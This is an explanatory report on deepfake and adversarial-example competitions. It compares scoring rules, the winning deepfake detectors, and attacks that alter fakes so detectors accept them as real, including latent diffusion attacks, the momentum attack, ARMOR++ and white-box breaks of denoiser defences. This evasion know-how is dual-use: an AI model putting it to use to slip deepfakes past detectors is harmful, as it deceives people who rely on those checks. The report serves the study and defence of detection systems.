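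When a score is a sum, teams can trade one part for another at a fixed rate. A team would gain by giving up 0.1 of SSIM if this lowered the detectors' mean AUC by more than 0.05, regardless of the rest of its entry. A strong result on one part could also make up for a failure on another. A team that submitted the original photos without swapping any faces would have earned the full point for SSIM and about one more point for fooling the detectors, since they could only guess. The best total in the final ranking was 2.42. The rules required a real face swap, so this entry would not have been valid, but it shows how many points a team could earn by changing very little.

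The winners kept their changes small by pasting only the face region into the original photo to raise their SSIM score. They added adversarial noise to fool the detectors, then used a smoothing filter to recover some of the noise score. The organisers had introduced the noise score only at the start of the second round of face swaps, so teams had to adapt to a new formula partway through the contest.

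For DFGC 2022 the organisers dropped SSIM and the noise score because, in some cases, these did not match people's impressions of quality. They had five people rate the videos from 1 to 5 on realism, video quality, facial expression, mouth movement and likeness to the intended person. The new formula was:

$$\text{score} = \text{sum of the five average ratings} + 10 \times (1 - \text{detection score})$$

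The detection score was the average output of three leading detectors, where 1 meant "certainly fake". The winning entry, from JoyFang, earned 19.785 points from the ratings and 5.04 from the detectors, for a total of 24.825.

The score was still a sum, so teams could make up for a weakness in one part with strength in another. In the last round, felixrosberg's best entry earned 18.25 points from the ratings, fewer than the 19.37 of Lio's best entry. But it earned 4.09 points against the detectors, compared with 2.76 for Lio's, enough to put felixrosberg in third place. In principle, a face swap with perfect ratings that the detectors always caught would have earned 25 points and beaten the winner.

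If the organisers had multiplied the two parts, that perfect-looking but always detected swap would have scored zero. Multiplication suits a contest where an attack is useless unless it meets every requirement. AADD-2025 applied this strictly, giving a team no credit for image similarity unless it fooled the detector. Multiplication also makes the effect of a change depend on the rest of the entry. Under the CVPR formula, a team that raises its attack term from 20 to 40 improves its score even if it loses almost half of its image similarity, while a team that goes from 60 to 80 improves only if it loses less than a quarter. Teams with weak attacks therefore have more reason to damage the images than teams with strong attacks.

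The DFGC 2021 score used AUC, but the 2022 score used the detectors' outputs directly. Under the new formula, a detector that gave low scores to everything, as leobryan's tended to, would have given points to every maker of face swaps. The organisers' baseline entries, all made with the same program, earned 2.5, 5.8 and 2.6 points against the detectors in the three rounds. Both the clips and the detectors changed between rounds, so the cause of the variation is hard to isolate.

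The human ratings for realism, mouth movement and expression also overlapped, with pairwise correlations above 0.99 across the final-round entries. In effect, the organisers counted one quality three times, giving it 15 of the 25 rating points. The raters were graduate students from the organisers' laboratory who knew deepfakes well, so ordinary viewers might have scored the videos differently.

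## How good are the winning deepfake detectors, and how easily are they fooled?

The winning detector in the NTIRE 2026 deepfake contest rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real image more than nine times in ten, even when noise or compression has damaged the images. Teams in other contests have altered fakes so that detectors accept them as real, but they mostly attacked older and smaller detectors.

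### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Selim Seferbekov won Facebook's $1 million Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2020, which more than 2,000 teams entered. Facebook reported that his detector correctly labelled 65.18% of the videos in the private test set, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The best accuracy on the public test set was 82.56%, and Seferbekov ranked fourth there. Much of the drop came from the internet videos in the private set, on which even Seferbekov's log loss was barely better than if he had predicted a 50% chance of being fake for every video.

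Seferbekov's program found the faces in a sample of a video's frames and passed them to a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in small areas of an image and combines them into larger patterns. The network scored each face, and the program combined the scores into one for the whole video. Dolhansky and colleagues note that Seferbekov removed parts of the faces during training. This probably kept the network from relying on one area, such as the mouth, that another forgery method might leave unaltered.

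### NTIRE 2026: deepfakes in damaged images

Hopf and colleagues built all the images for their 2026 contest from CelebV-HQ, a collection of face videos. The fakes were either face swaps or reenactments, in which a program makes one person's face copy another's movements. The fakes among the 1,000 training images all came from one program, FaceSwap. The organisers added a second forgery method for the validation images, a third for the public test set and a fourth for the private one.

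They increased the damage to the images in the same way. The training images had common faults such as blur, compression, and changes of size or colour. The public test set also had scattered black and white dots, black-and-white filters, and faint, enlarged copies of the picture laid over the original.

Of the 337 participants, 57 reached the final leaderboard. The table gives the AUCs and parameter counts of the seven detectors that the organisers also ran on the private set. Parameters are the values a network learns in training.

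| Final rank | Team | Public AUC | Private AUC | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ShallowReal | 0.9218 | 0.9168 | 600 million |
| 2 | INTSIG | 0.8901 | 0.8824 | 4.2 billion |
| 3 | AntInternational | 0.9234 | 0.8691 | 7 billion |
| 4 | HCMUS-Aqua | 0.8775 | 0.8523 | 1.5 billion |
| 5 | acvlab | 0.8461 | 0.8007 | 505 million |
| 6 | Reagvis Lab | 0.8430 | 0.7934 | 732 million |
| 7 | Hit Virlab | 0.8418 | 0.7620 | 92 million |

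All seven detectors did worse on the private set, which included one more forgery method and two more kinds of damage. ShallowReal lost only 0.005, while Hit Virlab lost 0.080. The public scores of acvlab, Reagvis Lab and Hit Virlab were within 0.005 of one another, but their private scores spanned 0.039.

### How the winner adapted a pretrained model

ShallowReal started from DINOv3-Large, an image model from Meta. Meta trained the DINOv3 models on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images, so they learned general visual features rather than one task. The contest's 1,000 images would be far too few to train such a model from scratch. ShallowReal also used other data.

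DINOv3 is a transformer, a network in which every part of the image can influence how it interprets every other part. It cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of 1,024 numbers, called a token. ShallowReal's input of 656 by 656 pixels gives 41 by 41 squares, or 1,681 tokens. The model adds one token that summarises the image and four "registers" that hold other information about the whole image. Each layer then updates every token using information from the others.

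To adapt the model, ShallowReal used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Each layer multiplies its input by tables of weights. For a table $W$, the corrected version is:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds 1,048,576 weights. $B$ has 1,024 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 1,024 columns. ShallowReal set $r$ to 32, so $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536 numbers, about 6% as many as $W$. Training changes only these numbers, so the model is less likely to memorise the training images and lose the general features it started with. The team set $\alpha$ to 64, which doubles the correction.

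In the last part of the detector, ShallowReal joins the summary token, the four registers and the average of all the image tokens into one list of 6,144 numbers. A small two-layer network converts that list into a single score for "fake".

During training, ShallowReal randomly resized the images to between 384 and 1,152 pixels on each side so that the detector could not depend on one resolution. The team attached extra classifiers to the last four layers to make each layer produce useful features, then removed these classifiers after training. It also added a term to the training objective that drew the features of fakes closer to each other and away from those of real images. The model also skipped parts of its layers at random 10% of the time, a common way to limit memorisation. The team's description in the contest report gives no results with any of these steps left out, so it's hard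 to tell which of them mattered.

### Why other teams combined models and damaged their training images

ShallowReal won with a single model, but many of its rivals used an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one prediction. Averaging the models' scores can cancel out some of their mistakes, but it helps little when they fail on the same images, so teams tried to make their models differ.

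INTSIG used five models. Three analyzed the whole image. Two of these were based on DINOv3 and the third on MetaCLIP2, which had been trained on images paired with text. The other two models scored small patches and averaged only the 10% that looked most suspicious. This helps when a forger has changed a small area. If 20 patches out of 500 contain traces of a forgery, they will barely change an average over all 500, but they will noticeably change an average over the top 50.

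AntInternational combined two models built on DINOv3, one using the summary token and the other learning which patches to attend to. It weighted them 35% and 65%, based on experiments. The team had the best score on the public test set, but its score fell by 0.054 on the private set. The damage it applied to its training images included black-and-white conversion and scattered dots, both of which appeared in the public set. This training may have helped less against the two new kinds of damage in the private set, though Hopf and colleagues do not test this explanation.

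Teams damaged their own training images because noise, blur and compression can erase the fine traces that forgery programs leave. A detector trained only on clean images may rely on those traces and fail without them. HCMUS-Aqua collected 377,343 video frames from 14 datasets and applied 18 kinds of damage to them, including repeated compression and simulated loss of video data, so that its detector would rely more on features that survive such damage.

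A detector can also learn to mistake poor image quality for evidence of forgery. To prevent this, acvlab grouped its training images by quality and gave more weight to whichever group the detector handled worst.

The lower half of the ranking suggests that extra training data mattered at least as much as the choice of model. The team Zeke did no training and came ninth, with a public AUC of 0.824, using a detector that other researchers had trained on the deepfake collection DF40. NTR used a smaller DINOv3 model, left it unchanged and trained one simple layer on the contest's images alone. It came last of the 14 teams in the report, with 0.5999. Combining many models did not guarantee a good result, as PSU scored 0.7056 with seven networks that had 2 billion parameters in total.

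### NTIRE 2026: AI-generated images

A second NTIRE contest in 2026 covered images of any subject generated from text descriptions. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports that 511 participants registered and 20 teams submitted valid final entries. The dataset contained 108,750 real images and 185,750 images from 42 generators.

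The organisers tried to prevent detectors from succeeding by recognising the subject. They had a vision-language model describe each real image, turned the description into a shorter prompt, and gave it to the generators. They also matched the real and generated images in size, shape and compression. Otherwise a detector might have learned that, say, square images are usually fake.

Half the validation and test images went through one to five kinds of damage in a row. The contest used 36 kinds, including invisible watermarks and attacks designed to erase watermarks. The organisers calculated one AUC on the clean images and another, the "robust AUC", on the damaged ones. They ranked teams by the robust AUC, averaged over an open and a hidden test set.

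| Rank | Team | AUC on damaged images | AUC on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MICV | 0.9723 | 0.9974 |
| 2 | Ant International | 0.9721 | 0.9972 |
| 3 | TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.9251 | 0.9786 |
| 5 | vincentlc | 0.8730 | 0.9527 |
| 9 | ShallowReal | 0.8336 | 0.9953 |

MICV and Ant International finished 0.0002 apart, a gap too small to show that one detector is better. Both were far ahead of TeleAI-TeleGuard in third place.

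ShallowReal, the winner of the deepfake contest, came only ninth here with nearly the same design: DINOv3-Large, LoRA with the same settings, and the same six lists of features. It was close behind the two leaders on clean images, but its score fell by 0.16 on damaged ones, even though it had trained with the organisers' own damage program. A design that wins one contest on damaged images may do poorly in another, where both the fakes and the damage are different.

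MICV and Ant International used much more data and computing power. MICV, a team from Ant Group, combined six DINOv3 models and trained them on millions of images. Ant International fully retrained two DINOv3 models with 7 billion parameters each. Its system processed 2.21 images a second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and used 78 gigabytes of its memory. At that speed, checking 10 million images a day would take more than 50 A100s. Reagvis Labs kept its memory use below 4 gigabytes by running six smaller models one after another, and reached a robust AUC of 0.8603.

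The organisers also wanted to test detectors on generators missing from their training data. They took the generated training images from 20 open-source generators and kept most of the best open ones, such as Qwen-Image, for validation and testing, along with commercial systems such as Google's Nano Banana. However, both leading teams made their own training images with Qwen-Image, and MICV added images from Nano Banana Pro. Their results show how well a detector can do when its builders keep collecting images from new generators, but are weaker evidence of how well it would do on a generator that no one has yet collected images from.

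Detectors can be much less accurate on deepfakes in circulation. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) reports that detectors' accuracy fell from 99% on FaceForensics++, a standard benchmark, to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes.

### Fairness across skin tone and gender

A good overall score can also hide worse results for some groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of real photos of light-skinned people and 10% of real photos of dark-skinned people. If each group supplies half the real photos, the overall rate is 6%, which understates the rate for dark-skinned people. A contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference addressed this by testing how fair detectors were across skin tone and gender. Both NTIRE contests ranked teams by AUC over all the images, so they didn't specifically reward treating groups equally.

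### AADD-2025: making fakes pass as real

In AADD-2025, 13 teams altered AI-generated portraits so that detectors would classify them as real. The organisers sorted the images into 16 subsets by generator and quality. Some came from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step to form an image. Others came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

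Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025), in *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025*, describe the four detectors. Teams received two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and could examine them fully. The organisers withheld a transformer, ViT-B/16, and a second DenseNet-121 that analysed the image's frequencies, meaning how quickly brightness varies across it, instead of its pixels. The total score was:

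$$\text{score} = \sum_{f}\sum_{k} \text{SSIM}(I_k, I_k^{adv}) \times [f(I_k^{adv}) = \text{real}]$$

Here $I_k$ is an original fake, $I_k^{adv}$ is the altered version, $f$ is one of the four detectors, and the bracket is 1 if the detector is fooled and 0 otherwise. With 1,403 images and four detectors, the highest possible score was 5,612.

MR-CAS won with 2,740 points, followed by Safe AI with 2,709 and RoMa with 2,679. No team reached 2,806 points, the score for fooling both released detectors every time with no loss of similarity but never fooling the hidden ones.

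RoMa did well even though its attack rarely transferred to the hidden detectors. It fooled the released detectors on 98% to 99% of the images, with an average SSIM of 0.93, which earned 2,589 points. It earned only 90 more from the hidden detectors, where the transformer classified 45 of the 1,403 images as real and the frequency-based network classified 54 as real.

RoMa had expected hidden detectors and trained two surrogates, one with the same ViT-B/16 design as the hidden transformer. Göller and colleagues suggest that this helped so little because the organisers had trained their version on different real photos. The team kept the low-quality images almost unchanged, accepting weaker transfer to the hidden detectors. It allowed larger changes in the high-quality images, which fooled the hidden transformer 40 times, compared with five for the low-quality ones.

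Other leading teams probably fooled the hidden detectors more often, but with more visible changes. A team with an average SSIM of 0.74, the lowest that Battiato and colleagues report among the leaders, would need about 3,660 successes to score 2,709. At most 2,806 of those could be against the released detectors, so it would have fooled the hidden ones at least 850 times. The score therefore rewarded nearly invisible changes that worked on known detectors almost equally with larger changes that also worked on some unknown ones.

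### How the winner's attack differed

RoMa and many other attackers changed the pixels directly. RoMa used the detectors' gradients to add faint noise across the whole of each fake image. It had also tried ordinary edits, such as blurring and compression, but most of them failed to fool the released detectors. Patches that covered only part of the image had to be so large that they lowered the SSIM too much.

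MR-CAS changed the image inside a diffusion model instead. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, set out the method. They used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that works on a compressed representation of a picture, called a latent. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. A vision-language model describes the image. The description later helps the diffusion model rebuild it.
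2. Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses the image into a latent.
3. The program runs the diffusion process backwards for one or two of its 20 steps, which moves the latent slightly towards noise in a way that the model can reverse.
4. It adds a small change to the latent, lets the diffusion model remove the noise again, and decodes the result into an ordinary image.
5. It flips, crops or rotates this image at random and passes it to the detectors it can inspect. Their gradients show how to adjust the change to the latent.
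6. It repeats the last two steps, starting with a tight limit on the change and relaxing it gradually, to avoid altering the image more than necessary.

A pixel attack can change each pixel independently, which tends to produce grainy noise. Changing one value in a latent affects a whole block of pixels, and the decoder has learned to produce natural-looking pictures, so a latent attack tends to change textures and shapes in ways that fit the scene. In Pei and colleagues' examples, most of the changes are on the person rather than the background.

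One test measured whether attacks built on ResNet-50 also fooled DenseNet-121. A conventional pixel attack, limited to changes of 8 brightness levels, fooled DenseNet-121 on 15.35% of the images, with a structural similarity to the originals (SSIM) of 0.7876. Doubling the limit raised the success rate to 43.38% but cut the SSIM to 0.6032. The latent attack fooled DenseNet-121 on every image with an SSIM of 0.7814, a large advantage over the 8-level pixel attack at about the same similarity. Both networks are convolutional, so the test is weak evidence about transfer to a transformer.

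Battiato and colleagues concluded from the contest that latent attacks work better than pixel attacks. The scores support this only modestly, since RoMa used pixel noise and finished about 2% behind MR-CAS. They also found that attacks built on several networks transferred better, especially when those networks included both convolutional networks and transformers. Safe AI, which finished second, combined gradients from several models.

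### Later attacks on the same images

Two later papers used the AADD-2025 images and reported very different results on transfer. *MS-GAGA* (Ho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images and DenseNet-121 on 98.8%. The researchers targeted each detector in turn, building the attack on the other detector and two more convolutional networks. Their program made two altered versions of each fake, one with noise across the whole image and one with changes concentrated on the pixels that most affected the detector. It then chose between them by SSIM and by success against the target, so it did use the target's outputs.

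The average SSIM was 0.69, and one published example had an SSIM of only 0.27. Under the contest's scoring rule, MS-GAGA earned 1,921 points from the two detectors, fewer than the 2,589 RoMa earned from the same pair. RoMa had full access to both detectors, which made its task easier. Ho and colleagues did not test any transformers.

In *ARMOR++* (2026), Korgialas, Lee and colleagues built attacks on three convolutional networks and tested the finished images on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, without using the transformers' outputs to improve the images. Four of MS-GAGA's six authors also worked on this paper. The team trained all five detectors itself instead of using the contest's. Each detector was at least 96% accurate on the unaltered fakes. The table shows how often the transformers accepted an altered fake as real.

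| Attack | ViT-B/16, low-quality images | Swin-B, low-quality images | ViT-B/16, high-quality images | Swin-B, high-quality images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-GAGA | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| AutoAttack-PGD, a standard pixel attack | 19.6% | 18.3% | 14.9% | 13.1% |
| ARMOR, the earlier version | 39.6% | 37.1% | 28.3% | 25.9% |
| ARMOR++ | 44.3% | 40.8% | 32.1% | 28.7% |

In the same tests, MS-GAGA fooled the convolutional networks it was built on almost every time. Its near-perfect results in the earlier paper are therefore very weak evidence of how well it fools a different kind of network.

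ARMOR++ uses AI models to plan the attack. A vision-language model identifies areas of the fake worth changing, and a language model chooses the settings for five attack methods. These methods add noise, change a few pixels, warp the image slightly, alter its frequencies, or shuffle blocks of it while calculating gradients. The program then uses the three surrogates to search for the best mixture of the five changes, and repeats the process up to five times.

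The comparison somewhat favours ARMOR++, because it could raise its limit from 8 brightness levels to 16 when it stopped making progress, while MS-GAGA and the standard pixel attack stayed at 8. ARMOR++ also took about 75 seconds per image on one graphics processor, not counting the time for the AI models. That would slow down someone trying to flood a website with fakes, but it would hardly matter to someone hiding a single important one.

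Korgialas and colleagues also tried two defences on the ViT-B/16 detector with the low-quality images. Adversarial training, in which the detector trains on attacked images as well as ordinary ones, cut ARMOR++'s success rate from 44.3% to 19.8%, but it also reduced the detector's accuracy on unaltered images from 98.6% to 94.6%. The other defence, which resized each image at random and averaged five predictions, cut the success rate to 27.6%. They did not adapt the attack to either defence, as a determined attacker would, so the true protection may be weaker.

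### What changed in AADD-2026

RoMa's points in 2025 came almost entirely from detectors it could inspect. For 2026 the organisers made inspecting detectors much less useful by releasing two of eight and scoring teams on six. Some of the eight, including one of the two released, analysed frequencies. Teams could submit only one set of altered images, made from 1,600 fakes.

Before scoring the submitted images, the organisers also compressed them and made the kinds of changes that social media sites make to uploads. Compression can remove an attack made of very fine noise, so the new rule tested whether attacks would survive being posted online.

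The score now included LPIPS as well as SSIM. LPIPS compares the features a neural network extracts from two images, and a lower value means the images are more alike. It can register changes in texture that SSIM may score differently.

ACM Multimedia lists final scores for ten of the 21 registered teams. FakeBusters@UNISA won with 5,561.78 points, and CASALab MSU came second with 4,725.74. Both teams are from the University of Salerno. Mizhi Lab was third with 2,845.52. Safe AI, which came second in 2025, was eighth with 2,286.86.

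These totals are not directly comparable with those of 2025, because the images, detectors and formula all changed. But if each fooled detector was still worth at most one point per image, the maximum was 9,600 and FakeBusters earned 58% of it. MR-CAS earned 49% of the maximum in 2025, when it could inspect half the detectors and no one compressed its images afterwards. FakeBusters' result is therefore stronger evidence that attacks can transfer to unknown detectors and survive ordinary processing. The large gap between second and third place suggests that most teams had not worked out how to do this.

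### Would these attacks fool the NTIRE winners?

ShallowReal's AUC of 0.9168 and ARMOR++'s 44.3% success rate cannot be combined to estimate how often ShallowReal's detector would miss an attacked fake, because the AADD attacks were not tested on that detector or any other NTIRE winner. The two series also used different fakes. NTIRE's deepfake contest had face swaps and reenactments based on real videos, while AADD-2025 had entirely generated portraits.

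The NTIRE winners are probably vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Training on damaged images prepares a detector for random noise, but not for changes an attacker has chosen to mislead it. Many of the leading detectors are also built on DINOv3, which anyone can download. An attacker could use it as a surrogate to develop attacks, and a weakness in DINOv3 might carry over to several detectors.

On the other hand, these detectors are much larger than the ones in AADD-2025, and their builders retrained them with different data and methods. RoMa's experience shows that an attack can fail to transfer even when the surrogate and the target have the same design. An ensemble may be even harder to fool, since the attack has to shift the combined score of several models. Two-sided contests such as DFGC avoid some of this guesswork by testing the attacks directly against the detectors.

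## What happens when attackers and defenders compete against each other?

When attackers and defenders compete, the result depends heavily on what each side knows about the other and on who moves last. The winning defence at NIPS 2017 correctly classified 95.3% of the images that attackers had altered, but about six months later two researchers who had the code for the same kind of defence cut its accuracy to zero. In DFGC 2021, where the two sides took turns, the teams with the best deepfake detectors recovered from a poor second round by training them on the kinds of fakes they expected to face.

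### NIPS 2017: every attack against every defence

Google Brain, a research group at Google, organised the NIPS 2017 contest in three tracks. In the non-targeted attack track, teams altered images to make classifiers give any wrong label. In the targeted attack track, they had to make classifiers give a wrong label chosen by the organisers. In the defence track, teams submitted classifiers that had to label the altered images correctly. Kurakin and colleagues count 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences in the final round.

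Teams submitted their attacks and defences as programs. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers randomly set the largest allowed change at 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels and gave each attack 500 seconds to alter the batch. They then ran every defence on every altered image. An attack earned a point each time one of its images fooled a defence, and a defence earned a point for each image it labelled correctly. Teams had 1,000 images to practise on, and the final round used 5,000 others that the organisers had kept secret.

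TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its defence scored 691,044 out of a possible 725,000 points, based on 145 attacks on 5,000 images each. (The organisers excluded attacks that did not process all the images.) With so many attacks, one that fooled the defence on every image would lower its score by less than a percentage point. Many of the attacks were also weak. The fast gradient sign method, which the organisers ran as a baseline, ranked 44th among the non-targeted attacks.

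After the contest, the organisers also worked out how accurate each defence was against the one attack that hurt it most.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| erko | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |

A real attacker who could try several methods would keep the one that worked, so the worst case is often the more useful figure. Rafael Moraes, who placed 24th, had the best defence in the contest by that measure, but it still failed on almost half of the images.

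### How the momentum attack works

An attacker who takes many small steps along a surrogate model's gradient will nearly always fool the surrogate. But TSAIL found that the more steps such an attack took, the less often it fooled other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explain this as a kind of overfitting: the attack ends up exploiting peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks do not share. Their remedy was to make each step depend on all the earlier gradients as well as the current one:

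$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $g_t$ is a running total of gradients that starts at zero, $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep, and $\alpha$ is the size of a step. Each step goes as follows:

1. The program calculates the gradient of the surrogate's error for the current image.
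2. It divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that a step with unusually large gradients does not swamp the others.
3. It adds the result to the running total. TSAIL set $\mu$ to 1, which keeps the whole of the old total.
4. It moves each pixel up or down by $\alpha$, according to the sign of that pixel's total. With a limit of 16 brightness levels and ten steps, $\alpha$ is 1.6.

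Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel over four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 2. Without momentum, the pixel's value rises twice, falls once and rises again, finishing two steps above where it started. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, so the value rises every time and finishes four steps above. Dong and colleagues think the steadier direction helps the attack avoid weak spots that only the surrogate has. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the attack transfers better because it changes the image more overall.

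The table shows how often attacks built on one network, Inception v3, and limited to 16 levels fooled that network and two others. The last network had been adversarially trained on attacks from several models.

| Attack | Inception v3 (the surrogate) | Inception v4 | Hardened Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 4.8% |
| Ten steps | 100% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 7.8% |

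Momentum more than doubled the ten-step attack's success against Inception v4, but more than 90% of the attacks still failed against the hardened network. TSAIL did better by attacking several surrogates together, averaging their raw class scores before converting them into probabilities. With six surrogates, the momentum attack fooled a seventh, hardened network on 23% to 40% of the images, depending on the network. That was at least twice the rate without momentum.

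In the non-targeted track, TSAIL used eight surrogates and fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average. According to *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), the team chose its surrogates mainly by how likely defenders were to use them. Guessing the defenders' choices well helped in this track and mattered even more in the targeted one, where TSAIL's attacks did not transfer at all. The team stopped trying to fool unknown networks, concentrated on a few popular ones, and won with a success rate of 40.2%.

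The momentum attack remained in use after the contest. The winners of DFGC 2021's detection track used it to make training data, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still describes it as one of the typical attacks of its kind.

### How the winning defence works

TSAIL's defence used a second neural network, a denoiser, to clean each image before classifying it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a denoiser in the usual way, by making the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. It removed much of the noise but helped little against attacks built on the classifier itself. When these attacks changed pixel values by up to 16 levels, the classifier got 13.8% of the images right with the denoiser and 14.4% without it. The small amount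 of remaining noise grew from layer to layer inside the classifier and was almost as disruptive as the original attack near the output.

The team therefore stopped comparing pixels and compared what happened inside the classifier:

1. The denoiser receives an attacked image, predicts the noise in it and subtracts that noise.
2. The classifier, whose weights stay fixed, processes both the cleaned image and the unaltered original.
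3. Training adjusts the denoiser to shrink the difference between the classifier's high-level outputs for the two images.

In the same test, a denoiser trained this way raised accuracy on attacked images from 14.4% to 69.2%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. The cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones, because the denoiser removed some of the attack but also added changes of its own that helped the classifier reach the right answer.

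For the contest, TSAIL trained a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers, using 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the four outputs. The runner-up, iyswim, used a publicly available hardened network without further training. It resized and padded each image at random in 30 different ways and averaged the predictions. The hardened network scored 77.3% by itself and 92.4% with this method.

### What happened once attackers knew the defences

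The contest's attackers did not know about the denoiser, so they had not built their attacks to get past it. In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and attacked it with a standard gradient method. They changed pixels by at most 4 brightness levels, the smallest limit in the contest. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, and they could make it assign any label they chose to every image.

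Athalye and Carlini had full access to the defence, which the contest's attackers did not. Liao and colleagues had argued that attacks with full access are less likely in practice, so protection against black-box attacks is more useful. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious attacker would suspect a defence and try to get round it. They added that even in a black-box attack, the attacker may know which method the defender uses and lack only the exact parameters. Their reply seems right for any defence that becomes popular, since its users cannot expect the method to stay secret.

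The organisers of the 2017 contest required teams to release their code, so entrants to the follow-up contest, CAAD 2018, could study the earlier winners. Sharma and colleagues won both attack tracks. When they resubmitted the momentum attack with fewer steps to meet a stricter time limit, it came seventh in a development round. They switched to a method that had finished fourth in 2017, which uses a network trained in advance to turn any image into an adversarial example. In their own tests, the momentum attack fooled TSAIL's 2017 defence on 69.9% of the images, while the trained network fooled it on all of them. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 32 levels, twice the highest limit in 2017, so the defence faced stronger attacks than it was built for.

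CAAD 2018 also scored defences more harshly, giving credit for an image only if the defence correctly classified every attacker's version of it. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) applies this rule to the 2017 winner, using the five best attacks from 2017 and the new 32-level limit. The winner's accuracy was 0.04%, or about 20 images out of 50,000. It would have been 13.4% without the two attacks that lowered it most.

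The winner of the 2018 defence track scored 50.6% against 48 unknown attackers. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other team scored below 10%. The winning network was trained entirely on attacked images, which its builders generated afresh at every step with an attack that used the network's current parameters. It also removed noise inside the network, and this denoising was part of the same training. Against a 100-step attack with full access and a 16-level limit, it still classified 40.4% of the images correctly, whereas the 2017 denoiser had scored zero under a tighter limit. Training a comparable network took 128 graphics processors about two days. This kind of training also lowered a standard network's accuracy on unaltered images from 78.9% to 62.3%.

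By late 2018, organisers were also letting attackers and defenders respond to each other continuously. In the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, they kept testing attacks against the current top five models, and models against the current best attacks. *Guessing Smart* (2018), written by the runners-up in the targeted attack track, reports that most of the winning models had been trained on adversarial examples from several networks. Denoisers, which had won a year earlier, were absent.

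### DFGC 2021: six weeks of alternating turns

In DFGC 2021, teams submitted face swaps in weeks one, three and five, and detectors in weeks two, four and six. Each face-swap entry contained 1,000 images, and all teams swapped the same faces. The detectors had to distinguish the face-swap sets on the creators' latest leaderboard from 1,000 real images, and a detector's score was its average AUC over those sets. The figures below come from the 2021 report by Peng and colleagues.

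| Detection round | Sets of fakes to catch | Detection teams on the leaderboard | Submissions | Best AUC | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 4 | 15 | 208 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Week 4 | 10 | 27 | 361 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Week 6 | 21 | 28 | 1,050 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The best detectors recovered in the last round, while the typical detector did worse each round. Later detectors were better at catching the same fakes, but most had not improved as quickly as the fakes had. The organisers scored the final face swaps twice, first against the detectors from week four and then, for the final ranking, against those from week six. The leading entry had 2.83 points the first time, but no entry finished with more than 2.42. Only the part of the score that measured success against detectors could change, so the detectors' average AUC on the former leader must have risen by at least 0.2. The median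 score for face swaps also fell, from 2.37 to 2.15.

### What the winning creators did

By the fifth week, nearly all the creators had dropped the face-swapping method used in the contest's training data, and a large share added adversarial noise. The winners started with FaceShifter, a network that puts one person's face on another's body, and trained a separate version for each pair of people, which gave clearer images and a better likeness. They then trained their own detector to stand in for the defenders' detectors, used it to add noise with the fast gradient sign method, and smoothed and blended the images.

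The runners-up trained a new version of the face-swapping model FaceShifter to imitate the original's output while fooling a detector, which kept training on the new fakes. For each image, they also chose the best-looking of three ways to blend the face into the photo.

The third-placed team trained one network to make the face swap and another to add noise meant to fool five detectors with different designs. The team left one copy of each detector fixed and kept training another, so that the noise would not depend on a weakness that a little more training could remove.

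### How the best detectors recovered

The rules limited detection teams to the contest's training videos but allowed them to make new fakes from those videos. All three leading teams did this, which let them practise on the kinds of fakes they expected from their opponents.

The winning detector sorted images into three classes: real, fake, and fake with adversarial noise. In the contest, the team counted both fake classes as fake. To make the noisy examples, the team attacked several simple networks with the momentum attack and another gradient method, altering either the whole image or only the face. Three-quarters of the fakes used to train the detector had this noise. The team also pasted deepfake faces onto real photos, which trained the detector to look for traces of blending.

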